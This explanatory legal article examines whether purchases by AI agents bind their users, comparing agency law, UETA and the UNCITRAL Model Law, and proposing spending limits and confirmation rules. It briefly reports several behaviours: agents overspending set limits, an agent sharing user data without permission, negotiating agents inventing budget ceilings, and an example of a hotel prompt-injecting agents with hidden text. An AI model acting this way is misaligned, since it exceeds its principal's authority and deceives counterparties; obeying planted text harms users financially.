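# Default authority rules, spending limits and human confirmation thresholds for AI agents

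## How an AI agent's acts come to bind its user

Default authority rules, spending limits and human confirmation thresholds are statutory or contractual rules that set in advance how far an AI agent can commit its user. An AI agent is software that carries out a task for a user by taking actions, such as placing an order, without a person reviewing each one. People and businesses now let agents buy goods, book travel and accept contract terms, but most legal systems have no special rule on how far that power goes. Courts must therefore decide disputes under general contract and agency law, plus any electronic commerce statute their country has.

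### The parties and an example

Four parties usually have a stake in a purchase by an AI agent. The user is the person or business the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the agent to the user. The counterparty is the seller or other party the agent deals with. The payment institution, typically a bank or card issuer, moves the user's money to the counterparty.

Suppose Ana, a consumer, lets an AI agent buy travel for her. In its settings she enters limits of €400 per purchase and €1,000 a month, and she stores her card and passport details. The agent then buys a non-refundable airline ticket for €900. Ana has bought nothing else that month, so the ticket exceeds only the per-purchase limit. The airline's website received her name, passport number and valid card details, but no notice of any limit. Ana finds the confirmation the next morning and wants her money back.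 She has contracts with the agent's provider and with her bank, but she and the airline dispute whether she has one with the airline.

Lawyers can take two approaches to deciding whether Ana is bound. Under the agency approach, they treat the software as if it were a human representative and look at the powers Ana gave it. Under the tool approach, they treat the software as equipment and attribute everything it produces to Ana. The two approaches can lead to opposite results in Ana's case.

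### The agency route

Agency is the legal relation in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and can change the principal's legal position, for instance by making a contract in the principal's name. Suppose Ana had given her instructions to a human assistant.

Actual authority is the power to act that a principal has given an agent, expressly or by implication. Ana's instructions give express authority to buy tickets up to €400. Implied authority covers the steps normally involved in buying them, such as accepting the airline's conditions of carriage, but it does not extend to buying a €900 ticket.

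An agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads a third party reasonably to believe that the agent is authorized. This protects the airline against limits it had no way of seeing. But the belief must trace back to something Ana did, so the assistant's own assurance that Ana allows any price does not count. A court might find that handing over a card and a passport is enough for an ordinary ticket. The airline's case is stronger if the assistant had booked expensive flights before and Ana had paid for each without complaint. It is weaker if the airline never knew of the assistant, because it then thought it was dealing with Ana herself and formed no belief about anyone's authority. This is often the case when software makes purchases online.

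Ratification is the principal's later approval of an act that the agent had no authority to do. It makes the act binding as if the agent had been authorized from the start. A principal can ratify an act through conduct alone. For example, if Ana's agent buys a flight without authority and she checks in knowing the price, she has ratified the purchase and must pay the fare. She has not ratified it if she instead writes to the airline to reject the purchase as soon as she sees the confirmation.

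If the assistant had no authority and Ana does not ratify the purchase, the airline cannot hold her to the ticket. In common-law countries it can usually sue the assistant instead, because a person who claims authority he lacks must compensate the other side.

Agency is a legal relation between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act, owes the principal duties of loyalty and obedience, and can pay damages. The comparison with software fails because software is not a legal person in most legal systems and can do none of these things. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting.

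Courts can still borrow from agency law by analogy, since Ana's settings look much like instructions to an assistant. The rules on authority could also apply directly, because the provider is a company and a company can be an agent. If the provider runs the software on its own servers on Ana's behalf, a court might find that the provider is legally her agent and that the AI agent is only the tool the provider uses. That would depend largely on who actually controls the purchases and on the provider's terms, which may well disclaim any such role.

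### The tool route in US law: section 14 of UETA

The central step in the tool route is attribution, which means legally treating what a system did as the act of a particular person. This route does not require authority. The best-known statute based on attribution is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA.

UETA's drafters called the software an "electronic agent", a confusing name because they did not mean an agent in the sense of agency law. Their official comments describe it as a machine that functions as a tool. They reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, since the tool has no will of its own. The drafters assumed a program that stays within its preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let software act "autonomously, and not just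 automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition in that light. Today's AI agents therefore fit under the statute fairly easily. If such an agent goes beyond its instructions, the general statement about tools still suggests that the user is responsible for the result, and the comments leave the effect of an electronic agent's own error mainly to the law of mistake.

Section 14 deals with automated transactions, meaning those in which no individual ordinarily reviews the acts or records of at least one side. It has three rules:

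1. Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other, even if no human knew what they were doing or looked at the resulting terms.
2. An electronic agent and a human can form a contract. The human may do so simply by taking a step that he is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the machine complete the deal, such as clicking a button.
3. The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

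The airline's booking system is itself an electronic agent, so Ana's ticket falls under rule 1. That rule stops her from arguing that no contract exists because no human meant to make one at that moment. The drafters say the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

A court needs section 9 to identify the contracting party, however, because section 14 does not. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. The record's effect depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, so a court could attribute the order to Ana and still have to decide its legal effect. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws was blunter in its prefatory note, writing that the actions of such machines "will bind the user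 of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

The drafters illustrate attribution with a computer that reorders stock when inventory data fall within set parameters, and with a carmaker's system that sends orders to a supplier on the same basis. In both examples the machine does what its owner set it to do, whereas Ana's agent bought outside the parameters she chose. If intention comes from programming and use, Ana can argue that her settings are the only part of the programming she contributed, and that they show an intention to spend no more than €400. The airline can answer that she also put the agent to use with a live card. The comments support both points, though the general statement about tools and the people who use them favours the airline.

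UETA is a uniform act, which a national body of lawyers drafts for state legislatures to adopt, and it has no force until a state enacts it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists every state except New York, plus the District of Columbia, as having done so, and treats UETA as part of the legal framework for purchases by AI tools. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, for example, follows the uniform wording closely. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reports that New York relies on its own electronic signatures statute and that some states changed the uniform text. California, for example, has a much longer list of exempt transactions. UETA's Section 14 is thus in force across most of the United States. It would govern Ana, who pays in euros, only if the law of an enacting state applied to her ticket.

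### The tool route in the UNCITRAL Model Law: Articles 5 and 7

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and that December the UN General Assembly recommended that states give it favourable consideration. A model law is a template for national legislation. It places no treaty obligations on states, and it binds private parties only once a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL wrote this one with AI in mind. Its definition of an automated system expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

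Article 5 has roughly the same effect as UETA's section 14. Under Article 5(1), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. Article 5(2), which legislatures may leave out, extends this protection to contracts that a system performs, and Article 5(3) extends it to single acts, such as an offer or an acceptance. The protection is narrow because it applies only when the lack of human review is the "sole ground" for refusal. A court can still refuse to enforce a contract because it breaches a consumer protection statute, or because the parties had agreed that a human must approve it.

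Attribution is the subject of Article 7, and UNCITRAL's text sets it out in four steps.

Under Article 7(1), if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure takes priority. They may have agreed on it in a framework contract or by accepting a platform's rules. For example, a booking platform's rules could provide that every order placed through a customer's login counts as that customer's order.

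If there is no such agreement, Article 7(2) attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and trade usage. The person need not have known of the individual operation, and her actual state of mind is irrelevant.

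Under Article 7(3), nobody can avoid having an AI agent's act attributed to them "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". According to the guide, a user's complaint that she did not expect the act falls under other law, chiefly the rules on mistake, and under the optional Article 8, which limits when a counterparty may rely on an unexpected act.

Article 7(4) separates attribution from its consequences, particularly liability. Attribution is ordinarily only a preliminary step that links the output to a person rather than to the machine. A court then applies the rest of the law to that person.

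Under Article 7, Ana is probably the buyer of the ticket, because she deployed the agent and set its limits, and the seat is in her name. The provider has far more control over how the software works, which is one of the factors, but it is unlikely to count as the buyer because it will not use the seat. Under Article 7(3), Ana's surprise does not help her.

Ana has one textual argument left. Article 7(2) refers to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and her purpose was to buy tickets for up to €400. A recorded limit is also a stronger objection than surprise, since it existed before the order and anyone can verify it. The argument is reasonable but probably fails, because the guide interprets "purpose" as the purpose of carrying out the action, doesn't require the user to be aware of individual operations, and treats the whole article as a way of identifying the person behind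 an output. On that reading, the limit is relevant to the later question of what follows from attribution.

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, in its edition of 1 September 2026, has no column for this text, which suggests that no state has reported an enactment (UNCITRAL, 2026). By contrast, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the new text appeared. National laws differ, and Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, considers those differences an obstacle to cross-border trade that relies on declarations by AI. The United Arab Emirates passed its own digital trade law in 2023.

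Work to spread the Model Law continues. In a May 2026 note, the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) included the rules on recognition, attribution and unexpected actions in a draft that would consolidate all of UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts, and it suggested that the attribution rule could be used outside contracts too. (The note cites that rule as article 6, but it is Article 7 in the adopted Model Law.) Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in a Canadian legal magazine, describes a template statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws. Businesses can already write the substance of the UNCITRAL Model Law into their own contracts by using the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The first phase of that project does not cover consumers such as Ana.

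### What remains uncertain about Ana's ticket

On the agency route, Ana has a good chance of not being bound by the ticket purchase, provided she objects promptly and has no history of letting such purchases pass. On the tool route, she is very likely bound. Few legal systems have decided which route applies to software that buys outside its settings, and UNCITRAL did not settle the question either. Its guide states that Article 7 does not displace the law of agency, and that the person who uses a system may be using it on behalf of someone else. That leaves room to argue that the provider used the system as Ana's legal agent and exceeded its authority.

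Even if the order is Ana's, the law of mistake might release her. Many legal systems allow this for a one-sided mistake only in narrow cases, typically where the other side knew or should have known of it. The airline saw a normal order at a normal price. It is also unclear whose mistake a court should look for, since Ana made none and the software has no mind. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule under which a user's state of mind could be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which she put it into operation. Such a rule might have let a court use Ana's settings as evidence of her intention. The drafters dropped it, partly because national requirements vary so much, and left judges to work out the relevant factors.

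The outcome is also uncertain because Ana is a consumer. The Model Law covers consumer purchases but gives way to consumer protection law, which differs from country to country. Resolving her dispute with the airline would also leave open her position with the software provider and her bank. She may have a claim against the provider for supplying software that did not follow its own settings, and Article 7 does not affect that claim. Her bank has to apply payment law on unauthorised transactions, which has its own tests, so the contract could bind her even if the payment was unauthorised, or the reverse.

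### Default rules, mandatory rules and the four proposals

Legislators and contract drafters could remove much of this doubt by fixing the agent's limits in advance, through either default or mandatory rules. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, as with Article 8 of the Model Law, which opens with that condition. The parties cannot agree to change a mandatory rule, such as the right under section 10 of UETA to undo certain input errors.

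The proposed rules are of four kinds:

- **A presumption about settings** would make the limits that the user records in the agent's settings the measure of its authority. Ana's €400 would then have legal weight of its own.
- **A cap** would set a maximum value that the agent may commit in one transaction, or in all transactions over a period.
- **A confirmation rule** would oblige the agent to get a person's approval before a large or irreversible commitment, meaning an act that nobody can undo, or only at substantial cost. A non-refundable €900 ticket could qualify on both counts.
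- **A loss rule** would determine who pays when the agent breaks a limit anyway: Ana, the provider, the airline or the bank.

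## Treating the user's settings as the limit of the agent's authority

A presumption of configured scope would give Ana's €400 limit a fixed legal effect. The configured scope is the set of limits in the agent's settings, such as permitted sellers, categories, amounts and dates. A court presumes that the user authorised any act inside those limits and no act outside them. A purchase must meet every limit, so the €900 ticket is outside the scope even though it breaks only one. The court uses the settings in force at the time of purchase, because otherwise a user could escape a bad deal by lowering a limit afterwards.

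### Three forms of the presumption

The presumption is a proposal, and neither UETA nor the UNCITRAL Model Law contains it. A legislature could adopt it as a rule of evidence, a rule between user and provider, or a rule that also binds the counterparty.

As a rule of evidence, the presumption only decides who has to prove what. The airline would have to show that Ana authorised the €900 ticket despite her settings. It might do so with a chat message in which she told the agent to go up to €1,000, or with earlier tickets above the limit that she paid for without complaint. Ana would have to prove that she had not authorised a €350 ticket. In countries that follow the tool route, she could prove that she never authorised a ticket and still have to pay for it. For the rule to matter there, the legislature would also have to make lack of authority a defence.

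If the presumption applies only between user and provider, it makes the settings part of what the provider promises. If Ana sets a limit of €400 and the agent spends €900, the provider has broken its contract with her, but the airline's sale still stands. This form is the easiest to justify, because the provider designed the settings screen and supplies the software that is supposed to apply the limits.

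If the rule also bound the airline, Ana would be released from the ticket purchase itself. The airline would lose a sale because of a limit it never saw, a loss that apparent authority normally protects sellers from. That result is much easier to justify if the agent shows its limits to sellers.

### The defences that UETA left out

The idea that a user might plead an agent's lack of authority predates today's AI agents. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, UETA's drafters received a preliminary working-group memorandum in 1999 that argued for treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, while preserving defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish's summary is one sentence long and the memorandum does not appear to be online, so it is unclear what users would have had to prove, or whether they could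 have relied on a private limit against an innocent seller. Ana could at least have tried pleading lack of authority, because her agent bought outside its recorded limits, and malfunction, if a software fault made it ignore them.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved UETA in July 1999 without these defences. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, objected that section 9 would hold users responsible even when their software malfunctioned or did something they had not foreseen or authorised. He called this "highly problematic" and expected merchants to hesitate to use software with an unlimited power to bind them. Businesses now use such agents anyway, so the risk seems to deter them less than he expected, but the gap he identified remains.

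UETA's rule on input errors does not fill this gap. Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction that resulted from her own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* presents this rule as a significant caveat to the principle that purchases by AI agents are binding. The rule would probably not help Ana, because she made no error and it was her own software that dealt with the airline's booking system.

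Kerr also argued from general contract law. Common-law courts judge agreement by outward conduct, so a contract binds a person if a reasonable observer would think he agreed, whatever he privately intended. Kerr argued that this test cannot reach an offer that a device originates in a way its user neither knew of nor predicted, because the user's own conduct did not signal assent to it. According to TinyFish, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin draw the opposite conclusion from the same test, that a person who deploys a contracting agent cannot plead ignorance of what it did.

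Kerr disagrees with Ayres and Balkin about whether the conduct that matters is the individual order or the decision to let an agent shop with a live card. For ordinary online purchases, Ayres and Balkin have the better argument, since an order from Ana's agent looks to the airline just like an order from Ana. Her recorded limit supports Kerr's position only if the airline could have learned about it.

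US federal law leaves room for either view. The E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". As TinyFish points out, the Act doesn't define when that is the case, and a Senate report on the predecessor bill left the question to existing common law. Courts have rarely had to answer it. The closest case TinyFish found is a 2020 decision in which Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had executed at roughly 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether there had been a mistake, and it expressly limited that reasoning to deterministic programs. A programmer's knowledge reveals much less about an AI agent that chooses purchases for itself. A dated record of the user's settings would give a court firmer evidence.

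### The draft ELI–UNCITRAL terms: what counts as unexpected

Businesses can adopt a version of the presumption by contract without waiting for a legislature. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for this purpose. Companies can put them in a framework agreement for a series of later deals, and a platform can put them in its terms for dealings among users. Version 7, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies have not approved. The project is due to end in March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

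Suppose Ana now runs a consultancy. Her firm and the airline have a framework agreement that contains the draft terms and allows automated systems to book economy tickets costing up to €1,500. The firm has set a limit of €400 per ticket in its agent's settings, but the agent buys a non-refundable economy ticket for €900.

The draft's main concept is the "unexpected outcome", an action whose legal effects the user may be able to avoid. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner found no common understanding of the phrase, so they offer three definitions for the parties to choose from.

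Under one definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system. The €900 ticket is below the agreed €1,500, so it is not unexpected, and the firm's private limit is irrelevant. If the parties had written a €400 limit into the framework agreement, the same ticket would be unexpected.

Another definition depends on whether the parties could reasonably have expected the action, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract. Economy tickets often cost €900, so the airline would probably win. The firm could reply that nobody expects software to ignore a number in its own settings, but the test concerns what both parties could expect, and the airline did not know about the number. The firm would have a stronger case if the agent had paid €900 on a route where fares are normally €90.

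The remaining definition, based on the user's settings, comes closest to the presumption of configured scope. An outcome is unexpected if it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set "in accordance with this contract". The €900 ticket deviates from the €400 limit, so the firm should succeed. The airline is subject to a limit it cannot see, but it agreed to that when it signed. A seller with bargaining power will presumably insist on the contract-based definition instead. The settings-based definition is also unusable where a party cannot technically set parameters, for instance because a platform supplies the system and fixes how it works.

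### The duties to configure the agent and to use an eligible one

The first model contract term, MCT1, obliges each party to make its system's settings "correspond" to the parameters or objectives in the contract, and to warrant that it has done so. Ana's firm set a limit of €400, but its contract allows €1,500. If "correspond" means "equal", the firm has broken MCT1. The airline can then argue that the firm did not set its limit in accordance with the contract, so the limit might not count under the settings-based definition. If "correspond" means "stay within", the firm has complied. The second reading makes better commercial sense, because a company should be free to spend less than its contracts permit. Parties who choose the settings-based definition should state in the agreement that "correspond" means "stay within".

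MCT1 matters most when the user makes an error. Suppose the framework agreement sets a maximum of €400, but an employee types €4,000 into the settings and the agent buys the €900 ticket. Under the settings-based definition, the purchase is not unexpected, because the agent obeyed its settings, so the ticket binds the firm. Under the contract-based definition, the purchase is unexpected, even though the firm's own typing error caused it. The firm has broken its warranty, so the airline could claim damages, but the draft leaves open whether the firm may still reject the ticket. The parties would need a further clause to prevent a careless user from benefiting.

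MCT2 deals with systems that the parties did not agree on. An "eligible" system is one that the contract lists or that meets its technical or functional requirements, although the parties may also admit any system suitable for contracting. If Ana's firm switches to an ineligible agent, the draft offers three consequences. Under Option A, the contract terms do not cover the agent's actions, so the parties fall back on national law and its uncertainties. Option B treats the use of the agent as a breach of contract. Option C makes the firm bear the legal effects of the agent's actions and compensate the airline for any loss. An optional paragraph adds that the firm may not then rely on the exclusion of unexpected outcomes, so it would have to pay the €900 whatever its settings were. This is harsh if an employee changed the software innocently, but it gives companies a strong reason to keep the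 list of eligible systems up to date.

### Attribution and notice under MCT4

MCT4 first provides that whoever uses an eligible system for the purposes of the contract bears the legal effects of its actions. It then offers four options for actions that went wrong. Options A, C and D depend on the definition of unexpected outcome that the parties have chosen. Option B depends instead on whether the party using the system could reasonably have expected the action, given the purposes for which the contract allows the system. The table applies each option to the €900 ticket, assuming that the parties chose the settings-based definition and that the firm's €400 limit complied with MCT1.

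| Option | The firm objects the next morning | The firm does nothing for a month | The firm wants to keep the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no legal effects for the user | Ticket does not bind the firm | Ticket does not bind the firm | No provision, so general law on ratification applies |
| B: objection and joint review | Ticket binds the firm unless the airline agrees to release it | Ticket binds the firm | The firm need do nothing |
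| C: notice to reject or to accept | Ticket does not bind the firm | Unclear, because silence has no stated consequence | The firm must promptly confirm |
| D: silence counts as acceptance | Ticket does not bind the firm | Ticket binds the firm | The firm need do nothing |

Option A is risky for the airline, which might hold a seat for weeks before discovering that nobody has to pay for it. Option B gives the firm little more than a right to ask, since the airline can refuse. Option D fits a non-refundable ticket best because it protects the firm's limit but requires the firm to object while the airline can still resell the seat. The draft does not define "promptly", and companies using agents at scale would want a fixed period.

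Whether the firm succeeds still depends on the definition. Under the contract-based definition, options A, C and D would all leave the firm with the ticket, because €900 is within the agreed €1,500.

The terms fit a little awkwardly with Article 7(3) of the Model Law, under which surprise alone is not a ground for denying attribution. The draft's commentary on option A excludes unexpected outcomes from attribution. In a country that had enacted the Model Law, the firm could plausibly answer that Article 7(1) gives priority to an agreed attribution procedure, or that MCT4 allocates legal effects, which Article 7(4) leaves to other rules. The clauses apply only between the parties, so they do not determine what the firm can recover from the agent's provider.

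### Permission in software and authority in law

Every form of the presumption faces the objection that permission in software differs from authority in law. The US law firm FBT Gibbons develops this point in an article on purchases by AI agents. Settings can record price ceilings, approved sellers and rules for substitutes, but legal authority depends on what the user actually authorised, what her words and conduct reasonably conveyed, how much discretion she gave the agent, and how the agent used it.

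In FBT Gibbons's example, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent picks a substitute from an unfamiliar seller, pays extra for overnight delivery and charges a company card. The platform can show that the purchase followed the substitution rule and stayed below the spending threshold. The office manager can answer that nobody agreed to a new seller, an extra charge for overnight delivery or a purchase without confirmation.

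The presumption favours the platform because the purchase was inside the configured scope. If the presumption is only a rule of evidence, the company can rebut it by producing the original request and a list of its approved suppliers. If it is conclusive, the company must pay for toner it did not ask for. Ana would have the same difficulty with a €350 ticket to the wrong city, since her settings specify a price but no destination.

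One reply is that the objection describes the present law, which a presumption would change. Organisations already give recorded limits legal weight. When a company tells its bank that one director may approve payments of up to €10,000, both sides treat that figure as the limit of the director's power, and the bank does not investigate what the board thought of each payment. FBT Gibbons accept that thresholds, seller lists and audit logs will help, and that business practice may resolve many of the ambiguities before courts do.

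The toner case nevertheless shows a difference between the two halves of the presumption. A limit is good evidence of what a user refused but not of what she wanted, because someone who sets a limit of €400 has not asked for everything that costs less. A legislature could therefore adopt only the half that concerns acts outside the settings. But sellers would then gain no certainty about purchases inside the limits, and users could more easily reject deals they regretted.

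A better solution is to let the seller, but not the provider, rely on the presumption for purchases inside the limits. The company would have to pay the toner seller, which did nothing wrong, but could still claim against the provider for an agent that misread its request. FBT Gibbons's own analysis supports this division. It traces such disputes to how an agent ranks offers, chooses substitutes and infers preferences, which are product decisions the seller has no part in.

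### Incomplete instructions

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more generally that instructions are inevitably incomplete. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but doesn't specify which platform to use, what transactions to enter, which customers to target or how to market the products. Human agents face the same problem. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, requires an agent to interpret the principal's words and reasonably infer what she wants, and sometimes the agent must ask her. Kolt concludes that authority is a continuing process of interpretation and interaction, which would mean that no list of settings can fully define it.

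Small tasks can also leave gaps that a price limit would not cover. TinyFish describes a controlled study, accepted for the CHI 2026 conference, in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed, without asking anyone, to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it had concluded that the step was necessary.

The study shows that a legislature must decide what silence in the settings means. If the scope includes everything the user has not forbidden, the data sharing would be presumed authorised. If it includes only what she has expressly permitted, the agent might have to stop at every new screen. A workable rule would depend on whether the user has permitted the type of act. If she has permitted it, as with buying tickets, and set no limit on sellers, the agent may choose any seller. If she has not permitted it, as with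 sharing data for advertising, the act is outside the scope unless the permitted task really requires it. Agency law limits implied authority in a similar way.

The incompleteness of instructions is also a weaker objection to limits that an instruction does specify. In Kolt's example, the $100,000 figure is clear, so a court can hold the agent to it and leave the choice of platform and customers to interpretation.

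The harder problem is that a user may not want even a clear limit to apply in every case. Suppose the last seat to a family funeral costs €410. A human assistant would phone Ana, or buy the seat and explain. Under the presumption, the agent would lack authority to buy it, but Ana could ratify the purchase afterwards. She could therefore still get the seat if the agent bought it first, but might lose it if the agent had to wait for her answer. Kolt favours agents that are uncertain about their users' goals, because they are more likely to seek clarification, but he acknowledges that each question burdens the user and reduces the value of delegating.

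### Conflicting, preset and delegated limits

A chat instruction can contradict a setting. Suppose Ana's spending limit is €400 and she types, "Get me to Lisbon tomorrow, whatever it costs." In agency law, a principal can enlarge an agent's authority at any time, and a later, more specific instruction normally overrides an earlier, general one. If the settings always prevailed, Ana could demand a €900 ticket and then refuse to pay for it. But if chat instructions always overrode the settings, a loose remark or a message from someone else with access to her account could remove a limit she had set with care.

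The law could give immediate effect to a chat instruction that tightens a limit, such as "nothing over €200 this time", because a mistake would do the user little harm. An instruction that loosens a limit would take effect only after the agent had pointed out the conflict and Ana had confirmed the new figure. If the agent skipped that step, her message would still be evidence that she authorised the purchase, and could rebut the presumption. The draft ELI–UNCITRAL terms do not resolve the conflict. Their settings-based definition covers both "parameters" and "objectives" set by the user, so Ana's firm could cite the parameter of €400, and the airline could cite the objective of reaching Lisbon at any price.

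The presumption is weakest when the provider preset the limit and the user never saw it. Suppose Ana's agent comes with a limit of €1,000 and she never opens the settings. If it buys a €900 ticket she did not want, the purchase would be presumed authorised because it falls below a limit that the provider chose. Failing to change a setting she never saw is weak evidence that she consented to it. A preset limit should therefore count against the user only if she saw it and had a real chance to change it.

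A preset limit should still count against the provider. If the limit is €400 and the agent spends €900, the provider has failed to keep to its own figure, whether or not Ana knew about it. The ELI–UNCITRAL draft may not cover this case, because its settings-based definition refers to parameters "set by the user". A firm that relies on its provider's presets should confirm them formally or write the figures into the framework agreement.

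Delegation raises the question of whether the user's limit still applies. Suppose Ana's agent hands the booking to another company's software travel agent. It passes on the destination and card details but not the €400 limit, and the second agent buys the €900 ticket without breaking any instruction it received. In agency law, an agent cannot give a subagent more power than it has itself. If the presumption follows that principle, a court would judge the purchase by Ana's settings, however many agents were involved. This is fair as between Ana and her provider, because the provider's agent failed to pass on the limit.

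Under the ELI–UNCITRAL terms, a business could be worse off if its agent delegates. If the framework agreement lists only the firm's own agent as eligible, the second agent is ineligible and MCT2 governs its purchase. With option C and the optional paragraph, the firm would have to pay for the ticket and could not invoke its €400 limit, even though no employee chose the second agent or knew it was involved. A company whose agent can delegate should either make sure the framework agreement covers the systems the agent may call on or turn delegation off.

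## When the other party may rely on an act outside the limit

If Ana's hidden €400 limit releases her from the €900 ticket purchase, the airline bears a loss it could not have prevented. If she is still bound by the purchase, she can enforce the limit only against her own provider. Busch writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on who bears the risk when an agent exceeds a spending limit.

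The argument for letting the airline keep the sale is that Ana chose the system, the airline saw an ordinary order, and courts judge people in contract cases by their outward conduct.

### The user chose the system

In agency law, a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, apply this rule to software and add that principals often know more than counterparties about what a system can do. They simulated 100 negotiations in which two AI agents, given broad goals but no contract templates, bargained over a software licence. Every session ended in agreement. The agents wrote terms that nobody had specified and invented budget ceilings to improve their bargaining position. Gervais and Nay conclude that such surprises are a predictable result of delegation and strengthen the case for binding the user.

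The experiment does not quite cover Ana's case, because its agents had broad mandates, whereas Ana let her agent choose the flight but kept the decision on any price above €400 for herself. Sections 9 and 14 of UETA do not make a contract's validity depend on whether the system acted within its authorised scope, and the drafters left out the proposed defence of lack of authority. This contradicts Gervais and Nay, who write that contracts under UETA and the E-SIGN Act are valid only if the system acted within that scope, a condition that would release Ana.

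A consumer may also know little about the system she chose. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters, "none of which the user can observe or modify". A company that builds and tests its own purchasing agent fits the premise much better than Ana does.

Even so, Ana had more influence than the airline. She could compare providers, try the agent on cheap purchases first or withhold her card, and she has a contract with the provider to rely on if the software fails. A rule that protected users because they lacked control would also reward them for giving it up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same problem in tort law, where an operator could avoid liability by not controlling its agent if liability depended on how much control it exercised. The premise therefore holds as a comparison between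 user and seller, though the provider had far more control than either.

### The seller saw an ordinary order

This is true of Ana's ticket. The airline received a normal order at its own published fare, with a valid card and passport number. Gervais and Nay argue that sellers could not safely rely on such orders if users could disown them because "the AI went too far". They are discussing firms that publicly present a chatbot or procurement system as authorised to deal. Ana told the airline nothing about her agent, so apparent authority fits her case less well, but the airline has the same practical need to trust incoming orders.

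A seller's reliance on an order is not worth protecting if the seller manipulated the agent into placing it. Busch warns that dishonest traders could do this through prompt injection, which means planting commands in material that the agent reads, or by changing images in ways that people cannot see. For example, a hotel might hide text on its website telling AI agents to book the most expensive suite. The resulting order may look ordinary in the hotel's records even though the hotel caused it.

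The seller's case is also weaker if it knows that it is dealing with an AI agent. An airline that runs a booking interface for such agents can assume that many users have set limits, even if it does not know what they are. Whether it should have to ask about those limits depends on the cost of asking. It would be unreasonable to expect the airline to telephone every customer about a €900 ticket, but an automated check costs very little once the systems exist. Whether the airline can be excused for not knowing a user's limit therefore depends on the technology available when it accepted the order.

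### Contract law judges outward conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that because software has no intentions of the kind people have, the law should either ascribe intentions to AI agents or hold the people behind them to objective standards. In their view, the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, for instance so that fear of liability does not deter valuable speech. Today's AI programs have no liberty to protect, so that reason does not apply to them.

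Contract law already uses an objective standard, under which a party's undisclosed intention does not count. Ayres and Balkin therefore hold that a principal cannot plead ignorance of what her AI agent was doing. They cite Connecticut's enactment of section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA).

Ana could accept everything Ayres and Balkin write about ignorance and still argue that the order was unauthorised, because her complaint is that the agent disobeyed her. The objective standard defeats this argument only because she never disclosed the limit. If the airline had received it, a reasonable person in its position would have seen that she did not agree to pay €900.

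Ayres and Balkin also argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. By the same reasoning, a seller should not gain extra rights because its customer used software. If a human assistant had bought the ticket with neither actual nor apparent authority, the airline could usually have sued only him. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent that overspends by $50 and must pay the difference if it lacked authority for the extra spending. Software cannot pay, so treating it exactly like a human agent would require making the provider, or someone else, liable in the assistant's place.

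Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, regards the objective standard as a rule of evidence, which courts use to find out what people really agreed. On that view, there is no reason to enforce the output of language models "entirely disconnected from subjective intent". According to the law blog profhoffman, he compares such output to clouds that happen to form a sentence, which means nothing because nobody is communicating. He also argues, on the blog's account, that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, including autonomy and reliance, depend on people's mental states.

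If Toomey is right, Ana's dated €400 limit is better evidence of what she agreed to than an order her software wrote. But she did want a ticket and let the agent buy one, and the airline intended to sell seats at its published fares, so only the price was outside what she intended. Even a rule of evidence has to allocate the risk that the evidence misleads someone, and Ana chose to give the agent a working card, which made the order look genuine.

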